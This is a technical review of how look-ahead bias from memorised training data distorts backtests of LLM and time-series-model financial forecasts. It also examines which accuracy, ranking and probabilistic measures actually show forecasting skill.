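A model may have stored an outcome without using it when it reads a headline. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for this. In the June 2026 revision it works as follows:

1. Give the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share rose or fell that day. It must answer "up", "down" or "unknown".
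2. Read the probability that the model assigns to each answer before it produces one. The Lookahead Propensity is L = P(up) + P(down). It is near 1 if the model commits to a direction and near 0 if it answers "unknown".
3. In a separate prompt, give the model the previous day's headline and record its forecast s as +1 for good news, 0 for neutral or −1 for bad.
4. Fit a regression of the return r on both numbers and their product, with adjustments for each company and each date:

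   r = φ · s + η · L + δ · (s · L)

5. Repeat the procedure on dates after the training cutoff.

A forecast that is one step more favorable is associated with a return that is φ + δL higher. If δ is positive, headlines seem to predict returns better on days when the model commits to a remembered direction, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a sign of look-ahead bias.

They applied the test to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a cutoff of December 2023, using 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. Given only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". Kodak's share price more than quadrupled at one point that day, after the company had announced a government loan to make drug ingredients the day before. Over the whole sample, φ was 0.141 percent and δ was 0.162 percent, with a t-statistic of 3.64. A forecast one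 step more positive was therefore associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when L was 0 and 0.30 percentage points higher when L was 1.

L measures whether the model commits to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is right. Gao and colleagues checked whether the answers were right by predicting returns from P(up) − P(down) alone, without any headline. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference was associated with a return only about 0.03 standard deviations higher, so the model's recall is weak on average. But genuine forecasts of daily returns also have correlations of only a few hundredths with actual returns, so even weak recall can distort a backtest.

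The positive δ could also come from market turbulence. L averaged about 0.88 in 2020, when news coverage was heavy and share prices moved unusually far. If headlines have larger effects in turbulent times, the forecast will be associated with larger returns at those times even without recall. Dividing each return by the share's recent volatility would help separate the two explanations.

L never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries about 2024, after the cutoff, which is strong evidence that L reflects training. Gao and colleagues also report that δ was no longer significant in 2024, but this adds little, because when L is almost zero every day, the regression has almost no variation from which to estimate δ. The headline forecast still worked in 2024, when each step went with a return 0.44 percent higher, compared with 0.21 percent in the earlier years, so hindsight can't account for all of its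 predictive power.

An earlier abstract on the page for ABFER's *Annual Conference* (2026), a meeting of finance researchers, defines L as the likelihood that the prompt appeared in the training text. A test based on this definition could miss leakage if the model never saw a headline but learned from other articles how the share moved afterwards.

### Hiding names and forbidding hindsight

Masking removes names and dates from the input so that the model can't connect the text with later events. It often fails because the model can identify the company from the remaining text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of an investor call with names, places, numbers and dates masked. The model still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. In similar tests, it identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When given sets of undated front-page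 headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, it worked out the exact date for 47 percent of the sets from before its cutoff and 8 percent of those from after it.

Price histories can be just as recognisable. Wang replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescales prices to start at 100, but this doesn't hide the pattern of price changes. In early 2020 American shares lost a third of their value in 23 trading days, and few other periods look like that. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests its masking by having ten attackers try to identify the hidden data. Their failure would be reassuring, but a model could still use some other clue, such as the general state of an industry.

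Masking also removes legitimate information. An investor in 2019 could have known that a company had a long record of missing its targets, but a model given a masked headline can't use that record. If accuracy falls after masking, the researcher can't tell how much of the fall is due to lost hindsight and how much to lost background knowledge.

Telling the model to ignore later events is easier but less reliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked it whether quarterly US economic growth would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right for 97.6 percent of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 percent of later ones, but for only 40 percent of the few quarters after its real cutoff.

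A lower score under such an instruction wouldn't prove that it had worked either. The model might be forecasting without the later information, or it might be imitating a forecaster of the time while still using that information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no one can tell which is happening from the outputs alone. The same is true of a model trained further to "forget" later years, unless someone can verify what changed inside it.

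### Correcting the model's outputs

Some researchers try to subtract the hindsight when the model produces its answer. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small language models for this. They train one on the information to be forgotten, such as text from after 2010, and the other on text to be kept. If P is the large model's probability for a word, p the first small model's and q the second's, the corrected probability is proportional to

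P · (q / p)^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "up" a probability of 90 percent. The small model trained on later text gives it 80 percent, and the other gives it 50. With α = 1, the two answers get weights of 0.9 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.5625 for "up" and 0.1 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.25 for "down", so the corrected probability of "up" is 69 percent. With α = 2 it is 36 percent, and the forecast has changed direction.

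The result depends on α, and the researcher doesn't know what the large model would have answered without the later text. Merchant and Levy showed that the method greatly reduced the ability of Google's Gemma 3 to recall company mergers and hardly affected its general abilities. This doesn't show that corrected return forecasts match those of a model that never saw the future. Merchant and Levy also warn that the correction can become unstable when the small models predict an answer in a different format. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes a related correction, which prompts the model to reproduce what it has memorized and then subtracts that from its forecast. Choosing how much to subtract is difficult with this method too.

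### Models trained only up to a date

The most direct solution is to train a model only on text published by the forecast origin. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The researchers filtered pages by the date a crawler collected them, so each model's training data contains only pages that existed by its cutoff.

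They also trained the models to follow instructions. Present-day language models chose the source documents and wrote the questions and answers for this training, which could have reintroduced hindsight. To limit this, each question and answer could use only words from its source document and a list of connecting words. The choice of documents may still reflect a little hindsight.

Yan and colleagues then had the models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for a share. Each year's headlines were classified by a model whose training data ended in the previous year. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. The figure was 29.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 26.1 for Gemma-3-4B-it, two ordinary models whose training data covered much of the test period.

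This shows that a small model can extract a signal of that size from headlines without hindsight. Hindsight may still have improved the other two models' results. Those models have more than twice as many parameters and learned from different text, so they might have done better or worse than DatedGPT if their training data had ended on the same dates.

Comparing models within one family is more informative. When Yan and colleagues used the 2024 version of DatedGPT for every year's headlines, the figure rose about 17 percent, from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points. It rose from 29.6 to 32.7 for PIT-4B, a larger date-limited family. These gaps are a rough estimate of how much hindsight adds for small models. Some of DatedGPT's gain may come from the 2024 version's slightly better language skills, and larger models may have memorised much more.

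Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, with a t-statistic of 10.65. This does not mean that hindsight nearly doubles the signal. It comes from a regression of returns on the date-limited model's score, s_old, and the difference between the 2024 model's score and that one:

r = β₁ · s_old + β₂ · (s_new − s_old) = (β₁ − β₂) · s_old + β₂ · s_new

The premium is β₂ times the standard deviation of the difference. On the right-hand side, β₂ is the weight on the 2024 model's score when the older model's score is also available. Two models that make errors on different headlines would usually both get a positive weight, even if neither was trained on data from the test year, because each score helps correct the other's errors. Running the regression on two versions whose training data ends before the test year would show how much of the premium arises this way.

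Date-limited models take a lot of computing to train for their size. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and all are far smaller than the leading models. Researchers can use them to test whether news predicted returns, but not to measure how well a much larger model would have done in 2016.

### Pretrained time-series models

The training data of models pretrained on numbers can also include the test period. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, in which the test series was in the training data, from indirect leakage, in which a closely related series was. For a test on the S&P 500, training on the Dow Jones index over the same dates would be indirect leakage, because the two usually rise and fall together. Removing only the S&P 500 from the training data would therefore not prevent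 leakage.

Outsiders often can't check whether a model was pretrained on the test period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that Google's TimesFM appears to have been trained on a road traffic dataset that its developers also used to test it. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most of the models it tests have no published training cutoff date. It adds that their known training collections contain little financial data, which makes extensive memorisation of share prices less likely.

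Leakage of this kind would normally make a model look better, so it is a poor explanation for Rahimikia and colleagues' finding that pretrained models did worse than a forecast of zero on American shares. It is a much greater concern when a pretrained model appears to outperform.

### Testing after the cutoff

A model can't have learned an outcome that happened after its training data ended, so testing on later dates removes parametric leakage without masking or correction. A live test also removes most opportunities for feature leakage, because it records each forecast before the outcome exists. A historical test on dates after the cutoff can still contain ordinary errors. In Wang's 2026 data, a simple rule for trading on company news earned 32.0 basis points per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang used the minute of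 publication and traded at the next open.

Wang built a benchmark in which language models trade 56 large American shares, deciding what to buy and sell after every fifth market close. It covers 2020, 2022 and the 217 trading days from 2 January to 11 November 2026. All six models had cutoffs after 2022, so only the last period can be clean:

| Model | Training cutoff | 2026 test period |
|---|---|---|
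| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | After cutoff |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | After cutoff |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | After cutoff |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | Partly after cutoff |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | February 2026 | Partly after cutoff |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Partly after cutoff |

Across 91 runs in the three periods, no model earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to random shares from the same industry on the same day. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 would mean no skill. These results pool the clean and contaminated periods, so they don't measure post-cutoff performance alone. But recall should have helped the models in 2020 and 2022, at least when they saw real names and dates,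 so the lack of a clear advantage is stronger evidence against skill.

Little test data comes from after a model's training cutoff. If Claude Haiku 5.5's training data ran to the end of June 2026, only about 94 trading days, or 19 decisions, remain for a clean test. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in 2026. Live tests can be even shorter. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes LiveTradeBench, in which 21 language models traded for 50 days, and newer models can't be tested live on those same days.

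Researchers sometimes report a long test on data from before the model's training cutoff as their main result, and use a few months of data from after it as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that a short check can't separate skill from recall. Suppose a model predicts the direction of monthly returns correctly 60 percent of the time before its cutoff. Over the next 17 months, its measured accuracy will have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the check can hardly distinguish a true accuracy of 60 percent from one of 50 percent. If there is enough data from after the cutoff to be informative, the test on that data should be the main result.

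The clean test period also starts over with each new model, so the latest model always has the least test data. Researchers can avoid this by continuing to use the same version of a model with downloadable weights. Llama-3.3-70B's training data ended in December 2023, which leaves nearly three years of clean test data by December 2026, though the model is no longer among the strongest.

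## Do direction and ranking measures show skill better than RMSE?

Direction and ranking measures can reveal skill that RMSE hides when forecasts are too large, because multiplying all forecasts by the same positive number changes neither their signs nor their order. They can also suggest skill where there is none, because each gives a good score to some kind of uninformed forecast.

### Why 50 percent is the wrong reference

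Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the sign of the price change right. Readers tend to compare it with 50 percent, the score of a coin toss. Suppose prices rise in 70 percent of periods, and a model with no information about them predicts a rise 90 percent of the time. It is right in

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

or 66 percent of periods. That looks much better than a coin toss, but always predicting a rise would score 70 percent. The score from always predicting the more common direction is called the base rate.

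For shares, the base rate usually rises with the horizon. If returns are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a rise is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x (Christoffersen and Diebold, 2003, *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*). Nau's monthly S&P 500 figures give a base rate of about 51 percent for one day, 55 percent for one month and 68 percent for one year.

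A model can therefore seem to get better at longer horizons without any skill. Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, forecast the returns of 14 large American companies by combining an LSTM with decision trees:

| Horizon (trading days) | Model's accuracy | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% |
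| 252 | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% |

The researchers report the base rates and conclude that the 97.6 percent is not evidence of skill. Base rates also explain why the LSTM on its own scored 40.1 percent at 30 days, which they describe as below random chance. That is exactly 100 minus the base rate, the score the LSTM would get by predicting a fall every time. For 12 of the 14 shares, the accuracies of the LSTM alone and the trees alone add up to 100 percent, probably because one always predicted a fall and the other always a rise.

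The more common direction can also be a fall. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), 1,602 of 2,541 one-hour moves in the test were downward, a base rate of 63.05 percent. The forecasts were between 63 and 67 percent accurate, beating the base rate by about 3 percentage points at one hour and 12.1 points at 24 hours. The base rate must therefore have dropped to between 51 and 55 percent at 24 hours, whereas a steady downward drift would have raised it. This may be because hours with no price change count as falls. A model could then gain accuracy by recognising quiet hours, so unchanged prices need to be counted separately.

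### Four corrections for the base rate

The simplest correction is excess accuracy, which is the accuracy minus the base rate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on rises and the accuracy on falls. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and actual directions, each coded as 1 for a rise and 0 otherwise. The table compares three forecasters in a market that rises 70 percent of the time.

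| Forecaster | Accuracy | Excess accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a rise | 70% | 0 | 50% | Undefined |
| Uninformed, predicts a rise 90% of the time | 66% | −4 points | 50% | 0 |
| Right on 60% of rises and 60% of falls | 60% | −10 points | 60% | 0.18 |

The third forecaster has the lowest accuracy but is the only one with any information. Excess accuracy therefore has the same weakness as RMSE, because an informed forecaster can score lower than a trivial rule by predicting falls too often.

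The fourth correction is a statistical test from Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*. It compares the accuracy P with the accuracy P* that the same forecasts would have if they were unrelated to the outcomes. With y for the share of periods in which the price rose and x for the share in which the model predicted a rise,

P* = y · x + (1 − y)(1 − x)

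The third forecaster predicts a rise in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent of periods, so P* is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.46, or 51.6 percent. The actual accuracy is 60 percent. The test divides this difference by its standard error. In Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, the two economists show that the result is approximately

PT ≈ √T · r

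where T is the number of periods and r is the Matthews correlation. Over 250 independent periods the third forecaster gets about 2.9, and an uninformed forecaster would exceed 1.64 only about one time in twenty.

The test statistic is undefined for a model that always predicts a rise, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The test also detects skill too often when outcomes depend on each other, as overlapping 20-day returns do. The 2006 paper corrects for this by using standard errors that allow for the dependence.

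Even a correct positive result doesn't prove that a model can forecast returns. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that changing volatility makes the sign of a return partly predictable whenever the average return is not zero. Suppose the expected monthly return is always 0.57 percent, but the standard deviation is 3 percent in calm months and 8 percent in equally common turbulent ones. The probability of a rise is 57.5 percent in calm months and 52.8 percent in turbulent ones. A model that predicts rises in calm months and falls in turbulent ones has a balanced accuracy of 52.4 percent, even though shares rise in most of the months when it predicts a fall. The model has forecast only volatility, and anyone who sold shares when it predicted a fall would have lost money on average.

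### How an accuracy of 80 percent disappeared

*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) examines a result of this kind from the same project, in which Cheung fine-tuned Google's TimesFM on share prices using LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. An early version appeared to predict direction with 77.8 percent accuracy, while later versions specialised by industry scored closer to 50. Cheung was suspicious of the higher figure. It came from only about 45 test windows, so its standard error was about 6 percentage points even if the windows were independent.

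To recreate the original conditions, Cheung trained a model on the rising market from 2014 to 2023, then tested it on other shares over 2024 to 2026.

| Horizon (trading days) | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting a rise | 68.4% | 62.9% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 55.9% | 52.6% | 53.0% | 62.6% |

At 128 days, or about six months, the model scored 62.6 percent, 7.8 points below the base rate. A model that had no information and predicted a rise 81 percent of the time would have scored the same.

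The main experiment used 100 shares from the NASDAQ-100, an index dominated by technology companies, and 501 from the S&P 500, in three walk-forward rounds with test periods between 2020 and 2026. Cheung excluded 24 of the NASDAQ-100 shares and 107 of the S&P 500 shares from training and based the headline results on them. The "pooled" model learned from all the training shares, and the "sector" models each learned from one industry. The entries are excess accuracy in percentage points.

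| Shares and model | 2 days | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ-100, pooled | 3.6 | 6.1 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −8.1 |
| NASDAQ-100, as released | −4.7 | −0.7 | −5.3 | −1.7 | −6.2 | −1.1 | −15.1 |
| S&P 500, pooled | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| S&P 500, sector | −3.1 | −3.6 | −3.9 | 0.1 | −4.5 | −4.4 | −5.9 |
| S&P 500, as released | −2.4 | −2.2 | −7.4 | −2.8 | −8.0 | −5.9 | −12.5 |

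The confidence intervals for the pooled models included zero at every horizon, so even the 6.1 points at four days is not good evidence of skill. Specialising by industry made the forecasts worse, and at 128 days the sector models had significantly larger errors than the pooled model in two of the three rounds.

Cheung makes no claim of statistical significance about direction at 128 days, because the pooled model and the always-rise rule rarely disagreed. The model predicted a fall, and so disagreed with the rule, in only 5, 5 and 20 windows in the three S&P 500 rounds. Fine-tuning had mostly trained it to predict rises.

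Fine-tuning reduced the average error of the price forecasts from $16.31 to $15.15 on the S&P 500 shares and from $26.44 to $25.15 on the NASDAQ-100 shares. The simple benchmark forecasts had errors of $15.56 and $24.91, so the tuned model was slightly better on the S&P 500 shares and slightly worse on the NASDAQ-100 shares. Cheung used current index members, so survivorship bias probably raised the base rates. The comparison between the model and the always-rise rule is still fair in one respect, because both were tested on the same windows.

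### Ranking stocks is different from timing them

The information coefficient, or IC, is the correlation between forecast and realised returns. RankIC is the same correlation computed on ranks, so one extreme return can't dominate it. Investors who choose between stocks usually compute it across all stocks on one date and then average over dates. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) and *Which Past Matters?* (2026) both define RankIC this way, and the second requires at least 20 stocks at each forecast origin. The second paper also multiplies its correlations by 100, so an IC of "1.90%" is a correlation of 0.019, not a return.

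Here is one date with five stocks:

| Stock | Forecast return | Rank | Actual return | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3% | 1 | −1% | 1 |
| B | +0.2% | 2 | −3% | 3 |
| C | +0.1% | 3 | −2% | 2 |
| D | −0.1% | 4 | −5% | 5 |
| E | −0.2% | 5 | −4% | 4 |

The RankIC is 0.8, although every stock fell and the model got only two of the five directions right. An investor who bought A and bet against E would have gained 3 percent of the amount in each position. An investor who bought the three stocks with positive forecasts would have lost 2 percent.

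Other papers use the name IC for different measures. *FinTSB* (2025) correlates each stock's forecasts with its returns over time and averages the results over stocks. A model that always forecasts 1 percent for one stock and 2 percent for another can do well when ranked across stocks, but its correlation over time is undefined because its forecasts never change. A model that forecasts only the market, giving every stock the same number each day, can do well over time, but its correlation across stocks is undefined. *Kronos* (2025) uses two other versions. For prices, it correlates the predicted and actual paths over the steps of each forecast, and for returns, it pools all the samples of one type of asset. An IC of 0.05 in one paper may therefore not be comparable to an IC of 0.05 in another.

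The information coefficient (IC) for a single date is also very noisy. With 100 independent stocks, its standard error is about 0.10, twice a realistic correlation. Coggin and Hunter (1983), in *Problems in Measuring the Quality of Investment Information*, warned investment firms that an IC based on fewer than several thousand stocks has a large sampling error.

### What a correlation implies for direction

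For normally distributed forecasts and returns that both average zero, the correlation ρ determines the directional accuracy:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Anderson, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Orthant probabilities for robust correlation and structural performance enhancement*, trace the underlying result to the statistician William Sheppard in 1898 and show that it also holds for some distributions with more extreme values. Geometrically, two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the shadows of one randomly pointing arrow on two lines that meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow points into either of two wedges, each of angle θ. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the full circle's 2π, so the probability of opposite signs is θ/π. The accuracy is one minus this, which equals the formula above.

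| Correlation | Directional accuracy | Best possible R² against a zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.6% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 0.25% |
| 0.10 | 53.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.16 | 55.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.31 | 60.0% | 9.6% |

Readers can use the table to judge published results. An accuracy of 60 percent on daily returns would imply an R² near 10 percent, whereas typical values are below 1 percent. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) reports more believable figures. Its nine neural networks had average accuracies between 49.58 and 50.92 percent on cryptocurrencies, exchange rates and share indices. The highest of these 54 averages would correspond to a correlation of about 0.03.

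Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, reports 71.09 percent accuracy for a logistic regression, a simple model of the probability of a rise, on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Always predicting a rise was 52.57 percent accurate over the same 800 days. The model predicted whether the day's close would be above the previous day's close, but it already knew the day's opening price, so part of the move had happened before the forecast.

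By the arcsine formula, an accuracy of 71.09 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.615. If overnight and daytime moves are independent, the overnight move has that correlation with the whole day's move when it makes up 0.615², or 38 percent, of the whole day's variance. A forecast could then reach 71 percent accuracy just by repeating the sign of the overnight move. Chen states clearly that the forecast comes after the open and makes no trading claim, but someone who buys at the open can't earn the overnight move. Measuring accuracy from the open to the close would exclude that move.

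### What direction and ranks leave out

Some researchers prefer direction to RMSE because an investor often only has to choose whether to buy. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) makes this case and tests its forecasts with a rule that holds shares when their predicted return is above the safe rate and a safe asset when it is below. The argument is strongest when large gains or losses are at stake, but directional accuracy gives a 0.1 percent move the same weight as a 5 percent move. A forecaster who is right on 60 days with moves of 0.5 percent and wrong on 40 days with moves of 1 percent is 60 percent accurate but loses 10 percent in total.

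Scoring only the large predicted moves is a partial remedy, but it quickly leaves few days to score. In Chen's test, the accuracy of a decision-tree model rose from 58.4 percent on all 799 days to 72.7 percent on the 154 days when it predicted a move of at least 1 percent. The model was right on all five days when it predicted a move of at least 3 percent.

A model can also score well on correlation and rank measures while greatly overestimating how much stocks will move, as Toto did. An investor who only ranks stocks can ignore this error, but it matters to anyone using the forecasts to decide how much to borrow.

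Neither kind of measure includes trading costs. With normal returns, buying after a positive forecast and betting on a fall after a negative one earns ρ · σ · √(2/π) per trade on average. If the correlation ρ between forecasts and returns is 0.05 and the standard deviation σ of daily returns is 1 percent, that is 0.04 percent. The forecasts would get the direction right 51.6 percent of the time, which would be real skill, but a cost of 0.05 percent per trade would turn the gain into a loss.

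### One set of forecasts, several verdicts

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, applied several measures to the same pretrained models. The data were one-minute prices of futures on the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. Five models, Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex, forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes without further training. Each received the last 400 observations in four forms:

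- prices;
- log returns;
- log returns divided by recent volatility;
- returns over blocks of equal trading volume instead of equal time.

Upadhyay tested 160 combinations of five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets. He fixed the analysis plan in advance and used the main test data, from January 2025 to the spring of 2026, only once. A combination counted as an improvement only if its MAE was at least 0.5 percent below that of the no-change forecast and its 95 percent confidence interval was entirely below no-change.

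None of the 160 combinations succeeded. All had larger errors than the no-change forecast, and every confidence interval lay entirely on the side of larger error. The best combination's error was 0.7 percent larger. With prices as the input, errors were 2 to 15 percent larger, and one combination using volume blocks had an error 139 times as large as no-change. In a further test on 39 days in September and October 2026, without the volume blocks, none of the 120 combinations succeeded.

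Oversized forecasts explain much of this, but correcting their size did not reveal skill. On earlier development data, Upadhyay multiplied the forecasts based on returns by the constants that best fitted those same data. Even with this unfair advantage, the lowest error was only 0.35 percent below that of the no-change forecast, and almost no information about direction remained.

Kronos was tested in separate experiments because it needs opening, high, low and closing prices. Its 30-minute forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 on the development data show how much apparent skill can depend on the measure. The last column gives a simple rule's score on the same measure.

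| Measure | Pretrained models | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of price levels | 0.99969 to 0.99991 (all models) | 0.99991 (no-change) |
| RankIC within each day | +0.188 (Kronos) | +0.348 (revert to mean) |
| RankIC over all forecasts together | −0.032 (Kronos) | −0.026 (revert to mean) |
| MAE divided by that of no-change | 1.72 (Kronos) | 1 (no-change) |

The correlation between predicted and actual price levels exceeded 0.9996 for every model and horizon, but it was even higher for the no-change forecast. It is harder to see how the within-day RankIC can mislead.

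### How a rule earns +0.35 without skill

The revert-to-mean rule forecasts that the price will return to its average from the last 400 minutes, so it predicts a fall when the price is above that average and a rise when it is below. This rule has no predictive value on a random walk. Upadhyay made 12 forecasts a day, computed each day's rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and averaged the correlations over days.

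An example with just two forecasts a day can show the problem. Suppose the price starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at random, twice. Before each move, a simplified version of the rule forecasts a return to 0, so the predicted change is minus the current price. The first forecast is therefore always 0, and the second is −1 after a rise and +1 after a fall.

| Price moves | Forecasts | Ranking within the day |
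|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 0, −1 | None, since the outcomes are equal |
| Up, down | 0, −1 | Correct |
| Down, up | 0, +1 | Correct |
| Down, down | 0, +1 | None, since the outcomes are equal |

Whenever the two outcomes differ, the ranking is correct, even though every move was random. This happens because the first forecast, 0, counts as high or low only relative to the second, which depends on the move that the first was meant to predict. After an upward move, for example, the second forecast is −1, so the earlier 0 ranks higher.

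Pooling the forecasts from all days removes the effect. The first forecast is 0 in all four rows, so it can't be related to the outcome. The second is right in two rows and wrong in two.

For n forecasts a day, each about the next step, Upadhyay proves that the expected covariance within a day is

σ² · (n − 1) / (2n)

where σ² is the variance of a step. Computing a covariance means subtracting the day's average forecast, which contains prices from after the earlier forecasts. The day has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier outcome and a later forecast that contains it, and each pair has an expected product of −σ². Dividing their sum by n² and subtracting it gives the formula. For n = 2 the result is 0.25σ², which matches the four rows of the example.

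This proof covers the simplified rule and ordinary covariance, so Upadhyay used simulation for the real rule and for ranks. The test randomises signs:

1. Take the actual one-minute returns and keep their sizes.
2. Give each return a random sign, which removes any way of predicting direction but preserves the pattern of calm and busy periods.
3. Rebuild the price series, apply the rule at the same times of day, and compute the within-day RankIC.
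4. Repeat this 200 times and compare the results with the score on real data.

The randomised histories gave an average score of +0.331, with a range from +0.295 to +0.362, compared with +0.348 on real data. About 95 percent of the apparent skill therefore also appears in randomised histories, where no skill is possible, and 9 percent of these histories scored at least as high as the real one. At 120 minutes, the real score was +0.604 and the randomised average was +0.577. A momentum rule, which predicts that the recent trend will continue, scored below zero on both real and randomised data, so the measure also penalises some uninformed rules.

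Kronos's forecasts had a correlation of 0.857 with those of the revert-to-mean rule, which probably explains Kronos's +0.188. Upadhyay notes that this does not invalidate the results in the Kronos paper, which measures correlation along each predicted price path. That correlation averages zero on a random walk, but it can't be used to compare a model with a no-change forecast, because correlation is undefined when the forecast is flat.

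Two of Upadhyay's other positive results also looked weaker when compared with simple alternatives. Moirai forecast 5-minute volatility better than a standard statistical model, but an average of recent squared returns, which was already part of Moirai's input, did better still. Kronos's daily forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next day's returns over 349 days. That would be impressive on its own, but trading one small contract in the forecast direction earned $4,682, compared with $13,587 for always holding it. Over the next 119 days, the correlation was −0.008.

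The study can't rule out small amounts of skill. Upadhyay planted patterns in which each one-minute move was more likely than usual to repeat the sign of the previous one. When the probability of a repeat was below about 60 percent, even a forecaster who knew the pattern rarely passed the detection test. At 80 percent, the pretrained models recovered part of the pattern over 5 minutes but almost none of it over 30.

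### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecast can be informative even if its predicted direction never changes. Christoffersen and Diebold used the VIX, an index of expected volatility, to estimate the probability that the S&P 100 would beat a safe investment over the next 30 days. This probability ranged from 51 percent during the 1987 crash to 72 percent in the mid-1990s. The best directional forecast was therefore always that the S&P 100 would beat the safe investment, and the Pesaran-Timmermann test could not detect the information in the changing probabilities.

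Probabilistic scores can distinguish between forecasters who always predict the same direction. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, so lower is better. Suppose the true probability of a rise is 52 percent in half of all months and 72 percent in the other half. A forecaster who gives these probabilities gets an average Brier score of 0.226, compared with 0.236 for one who forecasts 62 percent every month, although both always expect a rise.

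The ranked probability score extends this to ordered groups. In the M6 competition, which ran from March 2022 to early 2023, teams forecast the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would finish in each fifth of the group, ranked by return. The score adds up the probabilities from one end of the ranking to the other, compares the running total with the outcome at each step, and averages the squared differences. Giving every fifth a probability of 20 percent scores 0.16, so a team has to score lower than that to beat equal guesses. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) found no clear connection between how well teams forecast and how well they invested.

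For a full range of possible returns, forecasters often give quantiles, such as the value that the return should fall below 5 percent of the time. The pinball loss scores a quantile forecast q at level τ against the outcome r:

τ · (r − q) if r is above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − r) if it is below

At the 5 percent level, the quantile loss is 19 times as large for an outcome below the quantile as for one equally far above it. Twice the average of this loss over many levels approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

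A simpler check is to count how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile. In Cheung's tests, prices ended below the fine-tuned model's 5 percent quantile about 44 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected from a well-calibrated forecast.

Good probabilistic scores may come entirely from forecasting volatility. To test whether the model also predicts direction, a researcher can compare its score with that of a distribution of the same width centred on a return of zero, or on the historical average return at longer horizons.

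| Question | Measure | Comparison | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close are the forecasts? | RMSE or out-of-sample R² on returns | No-change or historical mean | Information in forecasts of the wrong size |
| Is the direction right more often than a trivial rule? | Excess accuracy | Base rate | Size of moves, costs |
| Are predicted rises and falls related to actual ones? | Matthews correlation, Pesaran-Timmermann test | Accuracy expected without any relation | Size of moves, costs, changing probabilities |
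| Which stocks will do better than others? | RankIC across stocks on the same date | Zero, and simple ranking rules | Market direction, size of forecasts, costs |
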